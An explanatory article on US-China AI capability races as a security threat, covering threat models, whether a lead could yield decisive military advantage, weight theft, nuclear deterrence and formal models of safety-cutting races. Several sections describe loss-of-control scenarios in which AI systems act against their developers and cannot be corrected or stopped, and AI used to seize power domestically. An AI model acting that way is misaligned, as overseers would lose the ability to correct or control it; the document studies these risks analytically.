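# AI capability races between states as a catastrophic threat: models, conditions and evidence

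## What it means to treat an AI race as a security threat

An AI capability race is a competition in which each side speeds up its development of advanced AI because it fears the other will get there first. People usually have the United States and China in mind. Many officials and researchers regard such a race as a threat to national security, but they disagree about what the threat is. Some fear that the rival will win. Others fear the race itself, which they think could end in a war or in AI systems that nobody can stop, whichever country is ahead. The first group usually wants its own side to go faster, while the second wants both sides to slow down.

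### Threat models

Security specialists set out a worry of this kind as a threat model, which is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, under which conditions and with what consequence. For a family that keeps jewellery in a bedroom drawer, the actor might be a burglar with the capability to force an old window. His steps are to watch the street until the family goes on holiday, climb in at the back and empty the drawer. The conditions are that the house is empty and no neighbour is looking, and the consequence is the loss of the jewellery. Spelling this out helps the family check the worry and act on it. A better lock blocks one of the steps, a house-sitter removes one of the conditions, and if the jewels turn out to be glass, the loss would be small.

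National security analysts often compress the idea into a formula. The version in FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), a report from the Federation of American Scientists, is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses, in machines or institutions, that let a threat through. Multiplying the factors is useful mainly for showing that if any one of them is zero, so is the risk.

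AI fits this scheme awkwardly because some of the harms people expect from it are more like a house fire than a burglary, in that nobody intends them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. The paper instead traces pathways from a hazard through an event to a consequence. According to FAS, a vulnerability can also create a threat. If poor oversight of a very powerful AI system leads people to lose control of it, the system becomes a threat in its own right. Defining a threat as "who or what" could cause the harm covers all of these cases.

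Chin gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as examples of catastrophic scale. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classifies disasters by how well states can cope. A catastrophe demands the highest level of state response and is at first more than the state can manage. An existential disaster overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or in human extinction. A race could plausibly produce either, but showing that it could cause a catastrophe does not show that it could cause an existential disaster.

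### AGI, superintelligence and the security dilemma

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The paper reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each generation can help build a better one, and capability could rise very fast, which researchers call an intelligence explosion.

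Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It could happen suddenly, if a single system improves itself very quickly, or gradually, as Chin describes, if an economy hands more and more work to AI until people have little say left. Neither version requires the AI to be malicious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

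The security dilemma is a much older idea from international relations. Steps a state takes to defend itself make other states less secure and lead them to respond. A government that builds missiles to deter an attack looks to its neighbour a lot like a government preparing one. The neighbour arms as well, and both end up poorer and no safer. AI may make the problem worse because a rival's capabilities are hard to see. Planes and missiles can at least be counted, as Rendall and colleagues observe, whereas measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. A government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may well assume the worst.

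The term "AI race" also refers to two other contests. One is an arms race in deployed weapons, such as autonomous drones, where the harm comes from using the weapons and an outsider can count at least some of them. The other is commercial competition for customers, where a company that falls behind loses market share and a government can impose the same rules on every firm in its territory. In a capability race, states compete for the general ability to do cognitive work, which might lead to new weapons, cyberattacks and economic growth. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses the military and corporate races under a single heading. This is reasonable, because a model that a company trains for its customers may also be useful to an army. But the single heading obscures a difference in how the two races can be restrained. Regulation can sometimes restrain firms that would otherwise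 undercut each other on safety, but Rendall and colleagues note how hard this is to do beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

### Two opposed threat models

In one view of the threat, the actor is a rival state that reaches superintelligence first and so gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on others, including nuclear-armed states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the same danger as AI that lets whoever controls it take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. One suggested route is to defeat nuclear deterrence. A superintelligence might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence, leaving the enemy unable to threaten retaliation. The losing states would then be subject to a foreign power, possibly permanently. This view suggests trying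 to reach superintelligence first and slowing the rival down in the meantime.

If the race itself is the threat, two governments could cause harm even though each acts defensively and fairly sensibly by its own standards. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes three ways this might happen. A state might see its competitor's project as a threat to its existence and attack it. A hurried developer might lose control of what it has built. Or the developer might keep control, but the resulting concentration of power might destroy the liberal democracy the project was supposed to protect. Rendall and colleagues also list war and loss of control, but their third danger is being overtaken, since at most one side can win and it may not be the United States. They therefore count a rival's victory, which advocates of racing want to prevent, among the risks of racing. On this view,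 the remedy is restraint and cooperation on safety.

A precaution against one danger can make the other worse. If the family with the jewellery fits bars to its windows, the bars keep the burglar out but also make the house much harder to escape from in a fire.

Some arguments belong to neither camp. CNAS considers AI catastrophes especially likely to originate in China because the Communist Party is accelerating development, has a poor record of handling crises and censors news of accidents. On this view, China is dangerous because it might be careless, and it could do great harm without winning anything. This gives the United States little reason to race, since more pressure would presumably make a careless rival even more careless. CNAS's recommendations include preparing the United States for AI accidents abroad.

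### How the idea reached Congress

Both fears go back at least to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whoever built a superintelligence first might be able to take over the world, and that its makers might fail to control it. In 2016 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a formal model in which competing AI teams have an incentive to skimp on precautions. In 2023 *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* compared competition in AI with the nuclear arms race, in which each side served its own short-term interest and everyone ended up worse off. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the worry about control to argue for racing. He wrote that the United States should compete hard because "a healthy lead" would let it use some of its advantage to get safety right.

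Five months later the argument for racing had official backing. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. On 19 November 2024, in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The comparison is with the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Commission proposed two specific actions:

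- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them.
- The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the US system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

Neither action concerns safety. The Commission made 32 recommendations and listed this proposal first among the ten it considered most important. All 12 members voted to approve the report, but the report also covers Taiwan, consumer goods and many other subjects, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement on AGI than it may appear. Congress was free to ignore the recommendation.

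The Commission defines AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains, but then adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. A reader could therefore take the proposal as a plan to match human experts or to far surpass them. The case for a decisive advantage is much stronger if the systems far surpass human experts than if they only match them.

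The Commission has continued to focus on AI. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has a chapter on China's attempt to control AI technology from chips to finished models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report recommends independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) before they are used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also recommends requiring companies that export advanced AI chips to China to show that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

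Opinion in the United States remains divided. According to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down that month. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and then, on 29 September, signed a safety accord with AI executives.

### Five conditions

A threat model is only as good as its intermediate steps, and accounts of AI races often leave these vague. In Chin's pathway for geopolitical risk, a race raises tension between states and the tension leads to war, by way of a trigger that could be any event at all. That may be realistic, but nobody could test it, because it gives no indication of when a race would *not* lead to war. Five more definite conditions carry most of the weight in the arguments on both sides:

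1. Being first brings a very large advantage, at the extreme a decisive one.
2. Governments believe this and act on it.
3. Precautions cost speed, so that a side can gain time by taking fewer of them. This is the safety-speed trade-off.
4. Hurried development can end in catastrophe.
5. States cannot credibly agree to hold back, even if they would all prefer to.

The fear of a rival's victory depends mainly on how large an advantage winning would bring. If being first in AI brings about the same advantage as being first in earlier technologies did, a Chinese lead would leave the United States with less money and influence but still independent. The rival must also pursue the technology and be willing to exploit its lead (the rival's part of the second condition). This fear does not depend on the safety-speed trade-off or the possibility of catastrophe. The threat model applies best if advanced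 AI obeys its owner perfectly, because a state that has lost control of its AI has not won.

This fear alone does not justify a policy of racing. An agreement would be a less burdensome form of protection, so racing makes sense only if a credible agreement is out of reach. The winner must also be able to benefit from its victory, which requires either that hurried development be reasonably safe or that the lead be long enough for the winner to give some of it up for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept many of the central assumptions made by advocates of racing but still conclude that a race benefits nobody, including the likely winner. They allow that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty implausible and add that a state can influence what its opponent does.

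For those who fear the race itself, the conditions depend on which disaster they have in mind. Loss of control requires every condition on the list except the advantage itself: governments must believe in the advantage, precautions must slow development, haste must be dangerous and attempts at agreement must fail. War requires only the belief and the failure to agree, because a government can bomb its rival's data centres out of fear without taking any shortcuts on safety. The advantage does not have to be real in either case. Rendall and colleagues make this point about nuclear forces, arguing that worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the worries were unfounded. Proof that AI confers no great advantage would therefore show that the fear of a rival winning is unfounded, but it would remove the danger of the race only if governments accepted the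 proof.

Critics of racing need the condition about agreement to hold, because if states could readily agree to stop, the race would end. Yet the remedy these critics propose is an agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer that states are in a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. On this account, states fail to agree because they lack assurance about each other's restraint, not because they are determined to win, and governments can do something to provide that assurance.

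How seriously people take the list also depends on what they expect of AI. FAS describes three camps: one regards current AI as overhyped, another as a powerful but normal technology like electricity, and the third as a possible forerunner of autonomous systems that escape human control. A decisive advantage and a catastrophic loss of control both feature mainly in the third camp's view of the future.

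Katzke and Futerman also argue that these two possibilities would occur together. They reason that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers are most likely to lose control. If they are right, a government cannot cite the size of the advantage as its reason to race and then treat loss of control as a separate, smaller danger. But the argument doesn't cover more limited systems. A system that only found submarines might upset the nuclear balance without being hard to control, and a state that expected such a system could want to be first without expecting an intelligence explosion.

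## Whether the first state to build advanced AI could dominate the others

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test directly whether building one first would give a state a decisive advantage. But the claim depends on several steps between an early lead in AI and power over other states, and there is evidence about most of them.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Aschenbrenner gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In it, an intelligence explosion would give the leading state the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Some early results would be software, such as hacking tools that could cripple much of an enemy's forces. Drone swarms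 and huge numbers of missile interceptors would follow as robots took over the factories. Eventually sensors would find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones would sabotage missile launchers, and the interceptors would stop any missiles the enemy still fired. The enemy would then have lost its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his model for how a lead in AI could let one state dominate the others. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the US-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,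 and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", as Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap*. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, leaving the United States without a military equal. But Moscow still had thousands of nuclear warheads, so an eternal 1991 would not necessarily give anyone the power to conquer a nuclear state.

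Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, name these two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish who conquered the Aztec empire. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they don't conclude that any state should seek such dominance, because they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries.

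Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage in the full sense. To get one, a state needs four things:

1. A sudden jump in AI capability, so that a short lead becomes a large difference in power.
2. A lead that survives theft and imitation.
3. A way to convert the lead into usable force before the rival reacts.
4. The ability to defeat nuclear retaliation.

### How sudden the jump would have to be

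Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or interfere once they saw where the development was leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that dominance may require a wide gap in capability, such as level 30 against level 15, while advocates of racing seem to imagine a level that gives power over everyone below it, even those just one level below. If a wide gap is needed, a state that is narrowly first would not have a decisive advantage.

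A rough calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose advanced AI makes military research *s* times faster, and the follower gets the same AI *L* years after the leader. In the meantime the leader does *sL* years' worth of ordinary research and the follower does *L* years' worth, so the gap in military technology is

(*s* − 1) × *L* years.

If research goes ten times faster, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's century in a decade, a lead of two to three years produces a gap of 18 to 27 years, close to his Gulf War figure. A lead of six months produces a gap of only four and a half years. For a six-month lead to produce a 20-year gap, research would have to go 41 times faster, and for a two-month lead, 121 times faster. The claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore requires a much greater speedup than the claim that a lead of years could be.

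AI progress has sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

An intelligence explosion requires AI itself to accelerate AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the field, estimates that AI lets engineers at leading companies work about 1.6 times faster but speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is just one part of the labour and research also needs computing power for experiments. More recently, in November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before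 any further training. The evaluation group METR calculated from this record that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Believers in an intelligence explosion would expect this kind of change, but a sevenfold faster improvement in predicting text would not mean that weapons research advances seven times faster.

### How far ahead the United States is

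By some measures the American lead is now very small. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of the performance of the two countries' models. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, as models from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot did well. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in a state-owned newspaper, put the gap at around 3% by October, though the two sources may not have measured the same thing.

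The lead looks larger when measured in time. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a news analysis from late November, put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months. It attributed the lag to US export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs).

These figures don't necessarily conflict. Percentage gaps shrink as models approach the top score on a test. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another scores 94, the gap is about 3%, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how many months ago the leader's models reached the follower's present level, but they need a scale with no maximum score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes one way to build such a scale. The method uses a statistical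 model to estimate the difficulty of many tests and the capability of many AI models together, so researchers can compare two AI models that never took the same test.

A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At that rate, a six-month lead is about 1.67 doublings, so the leader's time horizon would be about 3.2 times the follower's. With a nine-month lead, it would be about 5.7 times as long. METR puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, so a follower six months behind would be at about eight and a half hours. The leader's AI could do several days of a programmer's work on its own, compared with one day for the follower's.

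The military effect of this difference is hard to judge, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and don't include military problems such as finding a submarine. The follower can also make up some of the difference by splitting long tasks into shorter ones and having people check the results. A threefold difference would matter most if some important capability had a threshold between the two levels. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example from military planning. Some moves look attractive until one thinks enough steps ahead, and a side whose AI can plan just past that point can set traps that its opponent cannot see. Difficult cyberattacks might have thresholds too. But the follower would cross the same threshold six months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly. A success rate of one half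 is also far too low for a nuclear first strike, though it is enough for a hacker who can try again.

Comparisons of public models can also miss part of the lead. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, points out that Anthropic's recently published capability data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Chinese companies may be holding models back as well, so a government would need to know about unreleased models in both countries to tell whether it is ahead.

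### Whether a lead would survive theft and imitation

A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the model without paying to develop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and a few months of work would probably not get them to four or five. Aschenbrenner argues that if China stole an AI system capable of doing AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion. He thinks it might then finish first by taking fewer precautions, in which case the American project would have helped it win.

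Chinese developers can also imitate leading models without stealing them, though more slowly, by reading published research, hiring people who know the methods and distilling models that anyone can pay to use. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Crippling any one of the Chinese companies would therefore probably not set China back much.

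How long a lead lasts depends partly on whether it consists of chips or better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has seen the company's data. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders usually overestimated the figure. *My picture of the present in AI* likewise attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to algorithms.

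A lead in AI is harder to keep if it depends more on training methods than on chips. Methods are easier to steal than data centres, because a spy might learn an important one in a short conversation. Export controls on chips would also do less to hold a rival back in that case.

On the other hand, researchers need computing power to find better methods, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a formal model in which investment in computing drives algorithmic progress. If the model is right, the state with the most chips would keep making discoveries first, even if each one eventually leaked. The model also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so the leader would have a steadier advantage but not a sudden jump.

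Followers benefit because the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, by a factor of about six according to Epoch's estimate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the factor at 16 to 60. A reader commented on the post that this result depends largely on a few models, notably Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without those models, the estimate would probably be close to earlier ones.

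Even at the lower figure of sixfold a year, a developer nine months behind needs only about a quarter of the compute that the leader used (6^0.75 ≈ 3.8). At 16-fold a year, it needs an eighth. China could therefore have far fewer chips than the United States and still stay less than a year behind, as long as the methods keep spreading. It would not catch up this way, because the leader would keep advancing too. The lag would probably stay fairly steady, and it would not lead to domination unless something widened it.

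Aschenbrenner argues that an intelligence explosion would let the first state dominate the others. A government project could also stop publishing its methods and stop selling access to its best models, which would prevent rivals from distilling them. It could use AI systems to find and fix its security flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might work, since nobody knows yet whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. But they argue, as do Katzke and Futerman, that a fast intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely. The project would also need good security before a rival steals the AI system that does its research.

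### Turning a lead into usable force

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that better ideas from AI would quickly become military power. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Even if AI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and information. Fearon thinks the largest military gains may go to whichever state reorganises its defence industry best, which depends more on competent government than on AI. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military that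 cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast who cannot open his jaw.

Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove much of this delay, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly so far. Cyberattacks are the more serious exception because they need no new factories. Fearon concedes that a state might greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while, if its AI could remove every enemy intrusion and disable the enemy's command systems. He does not know whether this is realistic.

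Slow procurement also hampers the defender. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of ordinary progress, and the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. A navy that takes decades to replace its submarines might not be able to respond in time, even if it fully understood the problem.

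Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders in conventional war, since attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that more dangerous. He still thinks a state with an early lead could take territory in some places. Drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI-enhanced targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Losing Taiwan would be a very serious defeat for the United States, but it would not put the United States under Chinese rule.

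### Defeating nuclear retaliation

To rule over a nuclear-armed rival, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroys nearly all of the rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence against those that remain. Fearon considers both unlikely. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried warheads at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment that nobody could test together beforehand.

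Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99% against each. But the chances may not be independent, because a single flaw in the command system might disable every weapon at once. Fearon answers that states can disconnect these systems from outside networks more rigorously, and that the effect of disabling them would be temporary unless the attacker followed up with force.

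The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon's suggestions include decoys, weapons hidden on the seabed, and missiles that hackers can't redirect because they take no instructions after launch. If submarines became detectable in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Baikal or Superior. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the enemy's cities. These options don't require the defender to have advanced AI.

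North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, but its small nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army, and a state usually cares a great deal about its own survival.

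Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would invent things nobody has thought of, including ways to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely. Fearon objects that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics permit, no policy offers protection, and it would make little sense to trust even our own government with such powers. This objection is a good reason not to base policy on unknown inventions, but it does not show that such inventions are impossible.

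Time is a bigger problem for Fearon's argument. His countermeasures depend on the defender noticing the danger and having long enough to act, and he acknowledges that politics and organisation would affect how fast a state responds. A jump in AI capability that took years would probably leave enough time, while one that took months might not. Some of the countermeasures, such as smuggled warheads and missiles that nobody can redirect, would also preserve deterrence only by increasing the risk of accidents.

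The argument also does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons, which are most countries. A state with subnuclear dominance might be able to coerce many of them, unless a nuclear-armed ally is willing to take risks for them.

The four requirements are correlated. A big enough jump in capability would make the lead harder to copy, shorten the time for countermeasures and produce better weapons, so multiplying four probabilities would understate the danger. If the jump is modest, all four become difficult to meet. On present evidence, a lead of six to nine months could bring real advantages in hacking and perhaps on the battlefield, but a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require research to accelerate well beyond anything yet measured.

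### Power inside the winning state

Katzke and Futerman consider what would happen inside a state that won. The people controlling the superintelligence might be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the national security establishment. If their system could overpower foreign armies, it could presumably overpower domestic opponents too. A coup would then be much easier, and liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people.

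Aschenbrenner describes the same mechanism in a dictatorship. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders or change sides. Robots programmed for perfect obedience would do neither, and AI surveillance could find dissenters before they organised. He hopes that constitutional traditions would prevent this in the United States. Katzke and Futerman agree that those traditions are worth defending but doubt that they would survive, since checks and balances work by dividing power and a superintelligence would concentrate it. They suggest that the superintelligence would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles takes time and public debate, and a secret race allows little of either.

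Seizing power at home would not require defeating nuclear retaliation, because citizens have no nuclear deterrent against their own government. AI far too weak to conquer China might therefore still be strong enough to help someone seize power in Washington. They would need an AI lead only over whoever might resist at home, not over other countries. Rivalry between American AI companies currently provides some protection, because no single group controls all of the best systems. A national project that merged the companies for speed or secrecy would remove that protection.

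## How competition lowers safety in formal models

The fear that a race will end in loss of control depends on the claim that a developer with a rival close behind will take fewer precautions than it would take alone. Formal models show how much of this follows from a few simple assumptions and which changes to those assumptions would increase or reduce the danger, but they can't show that governments behave this way.

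### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and switches on its AI, which works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. The losers never switch theirs on, so once a team has won, the losers' precautions don't affect the risk of disaster.

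A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the first team gets 1 − *e*. The enmity, *e*, is how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own, as a fraction of the difference between success and disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe a team that prefers a disaster to a rival's success.

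Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has two options:

- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, so the laggard can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake. To get the higher score it must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Its own AI then works with about that probability, so it can expect *s* − Δ.

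The laggard stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

This matches the formula in the paper. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) get the same result as a special case of a more general model, and they also derive the laggard's safety. When the lead is smaller than the enmity, the laggard's safety is (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. This makes its score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more precautions.

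If the lead is 0.2, the laggard could catch up by giving up a fifth of full precautions. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader takes full precautions and the risk is zero, because the laggard would rather lose than risk a disaster to win.

If the two teams are exactly level, the formula gives zero safety and certain disaster, even if there is only slight enmity between them. Each team can guarantee a win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other, so they keep undercutting each other until neither takes any. This seems implausible for two evenly matched and fairly friendly teams, and the extreme result comes from the rule that the higher score always wins.

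### More rivals and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is high, teams typically differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and the second best is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so the race is closer when there are more teams. If *μ* and enmity are both 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

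The paper's more surprising result concerns information. Its formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity | *μ* | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that doesn't know how strong it is can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues defended this case in 2013 on the grounds that organisations knew their own resources but had little idea how hard AI was to build. That is a poor description of a company that has since trained many generations of models.

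Whether rivals should know each other's capabilities depends on the circumstances. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes rare as *μ* rises. When capabilities are public, a team cuts corners if its rival's capability is close to its own, which can happen as easily with two strong teams as with two weak ones. Secrecy is therefore safer in the second row of the table, while openness is safer at the lower enmity in the third row.

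Secrecy can also reverse the effect of extra teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. But adding teams reduces the risk only when capability matters a great deal and teams can't see each other's capabilities.

### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the rule that the higher score always wins. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning is

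1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap)),

where the gap is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 1, a state that is ahead by 0.2 after precautions wins 55% of the time. If *m* is 20, it wins 98% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the precipice model.

Less decisive races are generally safer, because a state that gives up some safety gets only a slightly better chance of winning and so has less reason to give any up. The paper's example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say how much closer to a bomb extra effort would bring them. By 1942 American planners could forecast how long the work would take, so the reward for speed was clearer.

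Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until *m* reached about 6, and more dangerous above that. At that value, a state ahead by 0.2 wins 77% of the time. When capabilities are public, a weak laggard can see that cutting corners is pointless, but two close rivals can also see that a small sacrifice of safety would decide the race. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is very decisive.

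Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will think it is high when they expect rapid, predictable progress. In 2023 they warned against believing the hype, because experts then thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress has been much faster than those experts expected. If governments now see AI as a highly decisive race, publishing exact comparisons of American and Chinese models could do harm, even though they might calm a government that wrongly thinks it is behind.

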